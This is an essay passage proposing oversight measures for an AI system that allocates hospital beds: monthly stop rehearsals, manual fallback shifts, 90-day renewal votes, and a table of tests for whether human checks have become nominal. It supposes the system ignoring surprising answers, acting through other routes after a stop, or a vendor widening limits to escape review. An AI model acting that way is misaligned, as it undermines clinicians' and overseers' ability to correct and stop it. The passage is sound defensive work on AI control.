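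*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) models oversight as something that decays unless people keep investing in it. In the model, once oversight falls below what it has to cover, it decays faster, and restoring it takes far more investment than maintaining it would have. Li and Lu have not measured this in any working system, so it is only a reason for caution. The evidence that skills fade is more direct. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28% before AI arrived to 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so something else may have contributed.

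The hospital can begin by rehearsing the stop. Each month, outside the busiest hours, one of the five bodies suspends the system without warning the vendor. The auditor records how long it takes for the last automatic instruction to reach a ward and for staff to take over. They should also look for instructions that continue by another route, such as transfers already in the ambulance service's queue. A year of successful rehearsals is encouraging, but twelve successes in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a stop that fails up to 22% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about sixty successes in a row.

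The staff who take over need practice on whole shifts. If twelve coordinators, working in pairs, each allocate beds by hand for four shifts a year, 24 of the year's 1,095 shifts will be manual, or about 2%. The hospital should compare the results with those of earlier years, since a steady decline would show that the fallback is weakening even though the hospital still employs the staff. These shifts also protect the right to refuse. If nobody can run the wards without the system, the bodies will not dare to withhold permission, even if the rules allow them to.

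Permission to run should lapse every 90 days unless three of the five bodies vote to renew it, the same threshold as for a restart. The auditor, not the vendor, should operate the lock, and each body should hold one share of the key. The vote should be held two weeks before the deadline, so that a refusal leaves time to arrange the fallback, and no deadline should fall in the winter peak. Each vote should cover only one renewal. If permission lapses, the system suspends itself with its records intact and the coordinators take over.

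Finally, the auditor checks each dependence for signs that it has become nominal.

| Dependence | Warning sign | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors tell the system what patients need | It asks less each year, or ignores answers that surprise it | Have doctors reverse some answers in test cases and see whether its choices change | Require it to ask about any change of policy, however sure it is, and to show all its evidence |
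| The bodies permit it to run | Every renewal is unanimous and takes minutes | Plant a serious fault in the renewal papers | Rotate the reviewers, cut the number of routine requests, pay for an independent review |
| Doctors approve transfers | They approve planted bad requests about as often as ordinary ones | Plant bad requests and cancel them before anyone acts | Send fewer requests and allow more time for each |
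| Nurses and porters move patients | Staff who refuse an unsafe transfer face discipline, or a machine simply completes it | Ask a nurse to refuse a harmless test transfer and see whether it stops | Protect refusals in contracts, and keep a human step in every irreversible transfer |

The number of requests often matters more than the reviewers' diligence. If the system sends a doctor 200 requests in an eight-hour shift and each takes two minutes to read properly, reading them all would take six hours and forty minutes. A doctor with patients to see can't do that, however well trained. If the bodies instead agree on limits within which the system may act alone, and it sends only the 15 cases that fall outside them, the doctor needs half an hour. The bodies should then review the limits at every renewal, because a vendor that wanted fewer questions could ask for slightly wider limits each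 time.

Some dependence will still disappear for good reasons. If robots become safer than porters at moving patients, the hospital should probably use them. But it should first identify what the porters could refuse and give that power to someone else, for example by requiring a ward nurse to release each patient before a robot can move them. If the nurse's release later becomes automatic, the hospital will have lost the check, and the planted requests should reveal the loss.
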